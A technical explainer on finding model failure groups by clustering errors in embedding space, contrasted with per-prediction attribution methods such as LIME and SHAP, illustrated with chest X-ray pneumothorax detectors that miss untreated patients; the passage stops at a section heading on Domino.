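# Finding where a model fails by clustering its errors on inferred attributes, and how this differs from raw-feature explanations such as LIME

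## Why average accuracy hides failures, and the terms needed to describe them

Slice discovery methods look for the kinds of input on which a trained machine-learning model fails. Developers usually judge a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) by a single number, such as its accuracy over a test set of labelled examples. That number can be high while the model does very badly on some recognisable group of examples, and often nobody has recorded which examples belong to the group. Slice discovery methods take the model and a labelled dataset and return candidate groups. Some cluster the model's errors, while others estimate attributes of each input and search for combinations with a high error rate.

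An older and better-known family of tools explains one prediction at a time. LIME, published in 2016, is the usual example. It marks the pixels or words that pushed a model towards its answer. People use both these tools and error clustering to find out why a model goes wrong, which is one reason the two are confused.

### The chest-drain case

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" in a hospital archive therefore show patients already under treatment.

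Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and misses and noticed that collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) without a drain were unusually common among the misses. To check this, a radiologist labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present, and the team calculated the AUC for each group. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure for this kind of detector, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The positive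 predictive value, the share of the model's positive calls that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

Four in five pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed. The model performed worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed pneumothorax can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem *hidden stratification*, in which a dataset contains unrecognised subsets that differ in ways that matter, but the labels are too coarse to distinguish them.

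The comparison does not isolate the effect of the drain. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see, and radiologists often miss them too, so some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 may come from harder images, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge. Not every pneumothorax detector shows a gap this large. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial system trained on 124 labelled findings, including drains. On 2,557 chest X-ray studies, it did no worse on simple pneumothorax without a drain than on the test set as a whole, within a margin of 0.05 AUC. This suggests that labelling the drain during training can help, but the result needs outside confirmation because the lead author works for the vendor and the test data came from the same population as the training data.

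The pattern also appears, more weakly, in a newer type of model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on top of a medical image-and-text network and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Some of their drain labels came from another model, and when the researchers inspected five images, three labelled "no drain" contained one. Such labelling errors make the measured gap between the groups less trustworthy.

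### How the average absorbs a failure

Suppose we run a detector on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, of which 800 show a drain and 200 do not.

| Group | X-rays | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Without a drain | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

If *p* is the share of X-rays without a drain, the overall miss rate is

$$e_{\text{all}} = e_{\text{drain}} + p\,(e_{\text{no drain}} - e_{\text{drain}}),$$

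which here is 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 13%. The smaller the group, the less it moves the total. Had only 2% of the X-rays lacked a drain, the same 45% miss rate would have raised the overall figure from 5% to 5.8%, a difference that few developers would investigate.

A better average can also mislead. If the developers eliminated all 40 misses among the X-rays with drains, the overall miss rate would fall from 13% to 9%, but no untreated patient would benefit.

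### Slices and error slices

A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a characteristic a person could name, such as "no chest drain" or "taken at night". An *error slice* is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than on the rest of the data. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, a paper that introduced one of the main slice discovery methods, give the standard definition. Let *X* be an input, *Y* its true label, *h* the model and ℓ a performance measure for which higher is better. Let *S* equal 1 for inputs inside the slice and 0 for the others. The slice is an error slice if

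$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S=0] - \epsilon.$$

In words, a slice qualifies if expected performance inside it is lower than expected performance outside it by more than a threshold ε. The threshold depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues used accuracy in their experiments and set ε at 10 percentage points. In the constructed example, accuracy is 55% inside the no-drain slice and 95% outside it, so the slice qualifies with a gap of 40 points.

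Other researchers compare the slice with the whole population instead. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, require the model's average loss inside the slice to exceed its average loss over all the data by a threshold. The two comparisons can differ a good deal. For a slice that makes up a share *p* of the data,

$$a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{in}} = (1-p)\,(a_{\text{out}} - a_{\text{in}}),$$

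where *a* stands for accuracy. The no-drain slice trails the other X-rays by 40 points but trails the overall accuracy of 87% by only 32. For a slice that covered half the data, the shortfall against the whole would be half the shortfall against the rest. The *performance gap* of a slice means the difference on the left: accuracy on all the data minus accuracy on every input that fits the slice's description.

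The inequality alone would admit useless slices. The set of all 130 missed X-rays has an accuracy of zero and passes any threshold, but a developer learns nothing new from it. A slice therefore also needs *coherence*, the degree to which its members share one nameable characteristic. Large networks also fit their training data almost perfectly and make few informative mistakes on it, so Yu and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, search for error slices in data that the model did not see during training.

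### Where error slices come from

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted them by three origins: rare subgroups, misleading correlations and wrong labels.

A rare subgroup contributes little to the total loss, the quantity that training reduces, so a model can perform poorly on that subgroup and still have a low total loss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad classes only. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy fell by 14 points on dolphins and by 4 points on marine mammals, the broad class that includes them. When they did the same with mountains, accuracy fell by 19 points on mountains and by 5 points on their broad class.

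Misleading correlations produce the chest-drain type of failure. If an attribute goes together with the label in the training data, a model can use the attribute in place of what it is supposed to detect. It then errs when only one of the two is present, as with collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues deliberately created such a failure by training a necktie detector on celebrity photographs selected so that neckties and eyeglasses correlated at 0.8. The detector correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only about half of those in this group who wore eyeglasses.

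Wrong labels do damage when they concentrate in one group. This can happen when annotators disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or when an automatic labelling rule fails on images from one brand of scanner. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues replaced a quarter of the labels for mountains with random wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by 5 on the broad class containing them. The same change to dolphin labels lowered accuracy on dolphins by only 5 points, so the effect varies a lot between subgroups.

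The three origins overlap, and they leave out visual subtlety, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add as a further cause. In their bone X-rays, metal implants accounted for only about a tenth of the abnormal cases, yet the model detected them almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), presumably because metal is so conspicuous. Worn joints were far more common, but the model did much worse on them (AUC 0.76). They were also badly labelled, so the effects of subtlety and label noise are difficult to separate there.

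### Embeddings and clusters

To find an error slice that nobody has labelled, a method needs some measure of how similar inputs are. Most methods get this from an *embedding*. A neural network converts an image into successive lists of numbers as it computes its output, and an embedding is one of these lists, usually from a late layer. The numbers serve as coordinates that place each image in a space with perhaps hundreds of dimensions, where images that the network processes similarly lie close together. An error slice may then appear as a *failure region*, a part of the space with an unusually high density of mistakes. The axes have no names, so a region's position alone does not show what its images have in common.

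CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a *vision-language model*, a model trained on images and text. It has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training adjusted the two networks so that an image's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Images and text therefore share a single space, where a photograph of a dog lies near the phrase "a photo of a dog". This lets researchers compare a group of images directly with words.

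K-means clustering is the simplest way to divide points into groups. The user picks a number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means to the late-layer vectors of the pneumothorax X-rays and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, although the clustering used no drain labels. On the bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

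A Gaussian mixture is a more flexible version of k-means. It treats the data as a mix of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread in every direction and share of the points. A fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each point came from each cloud and adjusting the clouds to match those probabilities. A point can therefore belong 70% to one group and 30% to another, whereas k-means assigns each point to a single group. Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, extends this kind of model to take errors into account.

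### What is explained, and in which vocabulary

Slice discovery and LIME differ in two respects that people often confuse. The first is what they explain. LIME gives a *local explanation*, which accounts for a single prediction, such as why the model classified an X-ray as healthy. Slice discovery describes a group of mistakes, called an error slice. A person can be right about any one mistake in the slice and still be wrong about the group.

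The other difference is the vocabulary. A *raw feature* is a part of the input as given, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a table column. LIME produces a *feature attribution*, a local explanation that gives each raw feature a score for its effect on the prediction. An *inferred attribute* is a property of the whole input that the input does not record and that a person or another model must estimate, such as "has a chest drain". The two distinctions are independent, so all four combinations are possible:

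| | Raw features | Inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | "These pixels lowered the score for this X-ray" | "The model missed this case because it shows no drain" |
| A group of errors | "The model errs on applicants whose employment column reads *self-employed*" | "The model misses collapsed lungs without a drain" |

In the loan example in the lower left cell, a column in the table of applicants may already be a meaningful attribute. A developer who suspects the model of failing on self-employed applicants in one region can therefore filter two columns and compute the error rate, without an embedding or a second model. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that early work on slices mostly dealt with data of this kind, where a rule such as "nationality = Peruvian" defines a group. But a table may have no column for an attribute that matters to a lender, such as "income that varies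 with the season".

No single pixel in an X-ray can serve as such a column. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, and a bright one at a given position may belong to a rib in one patient, a drain in the next and a printed marker in a third. If the patient shifts slightly, the pixel values change even though the drain is still there. A rule such as "pixel 20,000 is bright" would group X-rays with nothing medically in common. The absence of a drain is even harder to represent, because it has no location in the image.

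Someone therefore has to supply labels for the attribute, and those labels are imperfect. CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, came without drain labels. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training a second network to infer them. That network reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, and the researchers used only its more confident predictions.

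Recorded attributes can suggest the wrong cause for a failure. A pneumothorax model in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) performed significantly differently on men and women, but the researchers no longer found a significant difference after balancing the data by the presence of drains. This doesn't prove that no difference remains, but it suggests that sex, which was recorded, was largely a proxy for drains, which were not. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same point about medical imaging in general, where the failures that matter in the clinic do not always correspond to the metadata developers have.

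## How LIME and other raw-feature explanations work

LIME avoids the labelling problem because it describes a prediction only in terms of parts of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, whose name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means it works on any classifier, since it needs only the model's outputs.

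### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to know why a network gave one X-ray a high score for pneumothorax. LIME works in five steps:

1. Split the input into parts. For an image, a segmentation algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches ("superpixels"). For a text, the parts are its words.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off. A switched-off patch turns grey, and a switched-off word disappears.
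3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which parts were on. The coefficient of each part is its score in the explanation.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports that, by default, the LIME software typically makes 1,000 copies of an image and fills each switched-off patch with that patch's average colour.

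In symbols, let *x* be the original input, *f* the model and *z* an altered copy. Let *z′* be the list of ones and zeros that records which parts of *z* are on, and let *g* be the linear model. LIME's explanation is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The sum measures how badly *g* approximates the model. The kernel π gives more weight to copies close to the original, equalling 1 for the original itself and falling towards 0 as the distance *D* grows, at a rate set by the width σ. The term Ω keeps the explanation short because it is zero if *g* uses at most *K* parts and infinite otherwise. Solving this exactly takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first choose *K* parts with the Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their weights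 by least squares.

Calling the parts "raw features" is a slight simplification. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the features a model computes with from an *interpretable representation*, the list *z′*. An image classifier takes in three colour values per pixel and a text classifier may take in word embeddings, but the explanation refers to patches or words. These are still pieces of the input, which limits what an explanation can express. In the LIME paper's example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no selection of patches explains the label because sepia is a property of the whole picture.

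LIME can find the parts of the input that a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models on book and DVD reviews so that each prediction depended on at most ten known words. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

### A worked example with three patches

Take an X-ray with three patches, showing a chest drain, the lung and the border of the image. Let *D*, *L* and *B* equal 1 when the patch is on and 0 when it is off, and suppose the model's score for pneumothorax is

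$$f = 0.05 + 0.5D + 0.1L + 0.3DL.$$

The last term makes the lung count for more when a drain is visible. The developer sees only the scores, not this formula. Let the squared distance be the number of patches switched off, and choose σ² = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, so that each patch switched off halves the weight.

| Drain | Lung | Border | Model's score | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.95 | 1 |
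| on | on | off | 0.95 | 1/2 |
| on | off | on | 0.55 | 1/2 |
| off | on | on | 0.15 | 1/2 |
| on | off | off | 0.55 | 1/4 |
| off | on | off | 0.15 | 1/4 |
| off | off | on | 0.05 | 1/4 |
| off | off | off | 0.05 | 1/8 |

With all eight combinations and this kernel, least squares reduces to a simple rule. A patch's coefficient is the weighted average score of the rows where it is on, minus the weighted average of the rows where it is off:

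- Drain: 0.817 − 0.117 = 0.70
- Lung: 0.683 − 0.383 = 0.30
- Border: 0.583 − 0.583 = 0

If *K* were 1, the explanation would keep only the drain. The fit is imperfect because the invented model is not linear. Removing the drain from the full X-ray lowers the score by 0.80, not 0.70. The developer would still correctly learn that this model relies on the drain.

### When the cause is missing from the input

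In an untreated patient whom the same model misses, the patch where a drain would have been shows ordinary chest wall, so *D* is 0 whichever patches LIME switches off. The score is 0.15 with the lung on and 0.05 with it off, so LIME gives the lung a weight of 0.10 and the other patches 0.

Those weights are accurate, since the lung is the only patch that affects the score in this picture. But the lung *raised* the score. The model missed the patient because the picture has no drain, which would have added 0.80. The weights can't show this because they cover only what is in the picture.

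The same limit applies to text, because LIME removes words from a document and never adds any. The limit does not apply to tables that record absence. In the LIME paper's opening illustration, a model predicts flu from a patient's record, and the explanation can list "no fatigue" as evidence against flu because the record has an entry for fatigue. If the hospital's table had a column for chest drains, LIME could likewise give "drain: no" a negative weight.

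Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this limit in image models. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Standard attributions rarely reveal this, because pictures of a class usually lack the concepts whose absence is evidence for that class. They therefore compute attributions for the class on pictures from *other* classes. If a network recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout, the snout gets a negative score for "Irish setter" in pictures of spaniels. They tested this on a small motion detector that they had wired by hand, so they knew that one output depended on the absence of right-to-left motion. The modified attributions showed this dependence, but the standard ones did not.

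For the X-ray model, the equivalent is to explain the "no pneumothorax" score on X-rays that contain a drain. The drain would get a negative weight. The developer still needs such X-rays and has to connect them with the missed patients. Hesse and colleagues also warn that attributions are noisy, so a negative attribution does not prove that the model uses a feature's absence.

### Huskies, wolves and the choice of examples

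In the best-known demonstration of LIME, the cause of the classifier's predictions is visible in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing the same pictures again with LIME's explanations.

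| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group. However, no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow just from a second viewing. The husky on snow is also an easy error for LIME to explain, because LIME can highlight the snow. The wolf without snow is harder because, as with the patient without a drain, the feature the model relies on is missing from the image.

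A developer cannot read an explanation for every input, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure, *submodular pick*, that selects a few to represent the whole model. It starts from a table *W* with one row per input and one column per word, where each entry is the size of that word's LIME weight. The importance of word *j* is

$$I_j=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}},$$

and the value of a selection *V* is the total importance of all words that appear in at least one selected explanation:

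$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\bigr]\,I_j.$$

A second explanation with the same words adds nothing to this total. Finding the best selection is computationally hard, but coverage is submodular, meaning that an extra explanation adds less the more the selection already covers. Adding the explanation that increases coverage most at each step therefore guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. In the LIME paper's simulations, simulated users chose the better of two models more reliably with this selection than with a random one, especially when they saw only a few explanations.

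The procedure is less useful for finding error slices. Its value function ignores whether predictions were right, so it selects examples from a small group of errors only if their explanations contain words that the others lack. It also requires each column to mean the same thing in every row. This is true of words but not of image patches or single pixels, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for future work.

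### Integrated gradients and SHAP

Two other feature attributions are about as widely known as LIME. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. It needs access to the network's gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input value. The user chooses a baseline *b*, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

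$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores add up to *f(x)* − *f(b)*. If the three patches of the worked example fade in from nothing, the gradient for the drain is 0.5 + 0.3α, which averages 0.65. The lung gets 0.25 and the border gets 0. These sum to 0.90, the difference between the score with all three patches (0.95) and the score with none (0.05).

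SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who cooperated. Let *v(S)* be the model's output when only the parts in *S* are on, and *M* the number of parts. The score of part *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average amount that part *i* adds when the parts are added in random order. The drain adds 0.50 if it comes before the lung and 0.80 if it comes after, so its score is 0.65. The lung adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. Integrated gradients gave the same numbers here, but the two methods often differ on real networks.

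Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, set out how close SHAP is to LIME. The Shapley values also come from a weighted linear fit, with no penalty for length and with a different kernel:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where |*z′*| is the number of parts that are on. The weight is infinite when all parts are on or all are off, which forces the fit to match the model exactly in those two cases. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), a part that is absent must score zero (missingness), and a part's score must not fall if its contribution to the model rises (consistency). The missingness property writes the chest-drain problem into the method. SHAP has nothing to which it could assign the missing 0.80 either.

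### Altered inputs unlike any real ones

Grey patches create pictures that no camera or scanner would produce, and the model may react to the grey itself. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), a classifier recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible.

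Grey patches can also fail to remove what they cover, because the outline remains. Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out the bird in 1,000 photographs, and a classifier still named the right species in 13.3% of them. When they blurred the bird instead, the classifier was right in 26.4%.

In tables, the trouble is impossible combinations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises LIME's usual sampling for ignoring dependencies between features. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, propose to average over realistic values instead. They keep a small set of features **z** fixed, fill in the remaining features **m** according to how likely they are given **z**, and calculate the expected prediction

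$$EP(\mathbf z)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf m\sim \Pr(\mathbf M\mid \mathbf z)}\,f(\mathbf z\mathbf m).$$

The explanation for a positive prediction is the set of at most *k* features that maximizes this value. The approach depends on an accurate model of how the features vary together, which is hard to obtain for images.

For images, researchers use an inpainter, a network that fills a hole with plausible content. When Agarwal and Nguyen used one to remove the birds from photographs instead of greying them out, the classifier still named the right species in only 8.9% of the photographs. In a separate experiment they put the inpainter into LIME, and the heatmaps located objects slightly better than ordinary LIME's, with an error of 26.6% against 28.1%. Lindl and colleagues replaced Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter with a newer one. The altered images scored 6.7 on a standard measure of distance from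 real photographs (lower is better), compared with 30.5 for ordinary LIME, which uses flat colour, and 56.5 for the older inpainter.

More realistic images improved the explanations less dramatically. To score an explanation, Lindl and colleagues cropped the image to the region it marked as important and measured how confidently the classifier recognised the crop, with a bonus for small crops. Their best version averaged −1.82 and LIME averaged −1.63, where lower is better. That gap is small compared with the variation between images, and the test covered 100 photographs and one classifier. In one picture, the inpainter redrew the rose hips it was supposed to remove, apparently because of leftover pixels at their edges, until the researchers widened the hole. Inpainting also only removes things, so it does not help with the missing drain.

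### Results that change with the random seed

The worked example used all eight combinations. An image with 50 patches has 2⁵⁰ combinations (about 10¹⁵), so LIME samples a tiny fraction, and each run draws a different sample. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times on each of 1,000 photographs, with 500 altered copies per run, and the heatmaps differed between runs. They trace part of the problem to the grey patches. In a separate check on 100,000 altered copies, the classifier assigned about 20.5% to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood. If the score for the class of interest is near zero whichever patches are greyed out, the linear model has little to fit except noise.

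Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainted version gave more consistent heatmaps than ordinary LIME, but Lindl and colleagues found the reverse in 2026. They ran each method ten times on 100 images and measured how well the runs agreed on the ranking of the ten most important patches, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, their own inpainting method 0.852 and their reimplementation of Agarwal and Nguyen's method 0.723. They suggest that inpainting scored lower because an inpainter fills the same hole differently depending on which other patches are missing, and because their widened holes overlap. The two studies also used different classifiers and measures of agreement, so it is still unclear whether realistic filling makes LIME more stable.

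Instability also varies by task. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) reports results from ten runs of LIME on energy-system data. The explanations were very consistent for fault detection but varied more for energy-use prediction, particularly for cases near the boundary between two types of building.

The cheapest remedy is to draw more samples, which reduces the random variation but not the errors caused by unrealistic inputs. Other proposals change the samples or the fitted model:

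- *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the variants with better sampling.
- *ITL-LIME* (2025) adds real examples from a related dataset when data are scarce, and reports more stable and more faithful explanations.
- *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the linear model with a non-linear one, which imitated the classifiers more closely and with less variation on tabular data.
- *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) substitutes a tree-based model.

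A stable explanation can still be wrong. Lindl and colleagues tried eight ways of colouring the missing patches in a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME never ranked the band-aid first.

### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

If altered inputs look different from real ones, a dishonest developer can exploit the difference. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model *e* from a biased classifier *f*, a harmless classifier ψ and a detector that recognises altered inputs:

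$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One of their datasets was COMPAS, which covers 6,172 criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. The biased classifier used only race, while the harmless one used an invented feature unrelated to race. On defendants held back for testing, the combined model made the same decisions as the biased one, yet LIME ranked the invented feature first every time. In one example, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0 and its weight for the invented feature went from 0 to 0.42.

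SHAP was harder to fool. A version of the attack designed for SHAP pushed race out of first place in the explanations for 84% of the COMPAS defendants, or 67% when the harmless classifier used two invented features. Slack and colleagues attribute this resistance to SHAP's local accuracy property, which tends to spread the scores over several features when none stands out. The modified attack also matched the biased classifier on only 91% of defendants.

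Slack and colleagues found that the attack failed when its detector could not tell altered inputs from real ones, so more realistic alterations should make LIME harder to fool. Chauhan and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results and tried a different defence, multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product withstood better detectors than SHAP alone did, and once it began to fail, it degraded more gradually than LIME. But they tested it only against detectors designed for LIME or SHAP separately, and acknowledge that a fair test needs an attack designed for the combination.

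Developers who debug their own models have no reason to mount such an attack, but the same problem can occur by accident when a model behaves differently on altered inputs, as with the freight car.

### Checking explanations from outside

A bank or employer that has to explain its decisions could make the explanations up. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many decisions and explanations outsiders would have to pool to detect this. They treat a local explanation as a region around an input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. To check the rule, an auditor needs other real cases that fall in the same region.

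How many cases an audit needs depends mainly on the *locality* λ, the smallest share of real inputs that any of the regions contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any auditing method with fewer than roughly 1/λ cases will fail for some model and set of explanations. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, so the bound is close to the best possible.

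In high dimensions, λ can be tiny. They construct a simple dataset of points on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball around it either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data. This limit is one case in 19,683 with ten dimensions, and fewer than one in 10⁴⁷ with a hundred. They argue that LIME's explanations of images are similarly local, although they did not measure this. Their proof does not apply to SHAP, whose scores do not come with a region.

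As a solution, they propose an independent auditor with fuller access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. A developer already has that access and can test as many inputs inside a region as needed, although most will again be altered copies rather than real X-rays.

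## Clustering errors in an embedding space

LIME cannot show a developer that a detector misses untreated patients, because no single X-ray contains the missing drain. The pattern becomes visible when someone puts many missed X-rays side by side. Methods that cluster errors automate this comparison, and most follow the same procedure:

1. Take a labelled set of images that the model did not train on and compute their embeddings.
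2. Group the vectors so that images in a group lie close together and the model's errors concentrate in a few groups.
3. Rank the groups by how badly the model does on them, and show the worst to a person.

### Why ordinary clustering does poorly

K-means uses only the positions of the images, so it divides them along whatever differences are largest in the embedding. In a set of chest X-rays, these might be the differences between front and side views. The missed patients would then be spread across several clusters, each with only a slightly raised error rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had some success with k-means on collapsed lungs, where the clusters happened to differ in how often the images showed chest drains, but not on metal implants in bone X-rays.

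d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, compared ordinary Gaussian mixtures with their own method, which searches for one region of high loss. They fitted 20 or 50 clusters to each of four datasets, so that a typical cluster was about as large as their region. On three datasets, their region had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, a set of Amazon reviews, two clusters had a higher loss but covered fewer reviews. The mixtures tended to split a large failure region between several clusters.

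Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the model's loss to each vector as an extra coordinate often fails, probably because the other coordinates outweigh the loss. If an embedding has 512 coordinates and each varies as much as the loss, the loss accounts for about 0.2% of the average squared distance between two images.

### GEORGE and Spotlight

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters each class separately. For the X-ray detector, it would take the model's late-layer activations for all the collapsed lungs and reduce them to at most two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It would then fit a Gaussian mixture to the reduced points, and repeat both steps for the healthy lungs. The number of clusters is chosen by silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its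 distance to the nearest other cluster. The clusters then serve as group labels for retraining the model.

Every image in a GEORGE cluster has the same true label, so a cluster never mixes misses with false alarms. But this also means GEORGE cannot find a failure that spans several classes. The method of d'Eon and colleagues found such failures on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In regions full of tools and regions full of dogs, the classifier confused neighbouring classes with one another.

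GEORGE's clusters can also be hard to interpret. When d'Eon and colleagues ran GEORGE on a model that predicts gender labels from photographs of faces, the worst clusters mixed camera angles, lighting and partly hidden faces. They were comparing GEORGE with their own competing method, but GEORGE's published results also contain noisy clusters. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that as few as one in seven images in a cluster came from the group on which the model was known to fail. This is better than chance, but a person viewing such a cluster would struggle to see what the failures have in common.

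Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, does not divide up the whole dataset. It looks for one ball-shaped region of the embedding where the average loss is as high as possible. Let *zᵢ* be the vector of image *i* and ℓᵢ the model's loss on it. The region has a centre μ and a precision τ (a larger τ makes it narrower), and each image gets a weight *kᵢ* that falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge:

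$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i k_i\ge S,\qquad k_i=\max\bigl(1-\tau\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\bigr).$$

Without the minimum size *S*, the best region would contain only the worst image. d'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest regions showed no pattern and the largest were too broad, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. For the 50,000 ImageNet images they used, the weights therefore had to add up to at least 1,000. If the model fails on a group of only 200 images, that group cannot fill such a region, so Spotlight has to add images on which the model may do well.

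The search starts with a region that covers everything and gradually shrinks it. To find a second region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the images it has already highlighted and searches again.

On the Amazon reviews, the first region Spotlight found contained reviews in Spanish, which a sentiment classifier trained on English consistently labelled negative. Sorting the reviews by loss would have missed this, because the reviews with the highest losses were mostly mislabelled ones, such as a complaint filed with four or five stars. The results on chest X-rays were less convincing. Spotlight found X-rays with a letter "R" at the side and X-rays with very high contrast, but both were easy to spot among the images with the highest losses.

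### Domino's mixture model

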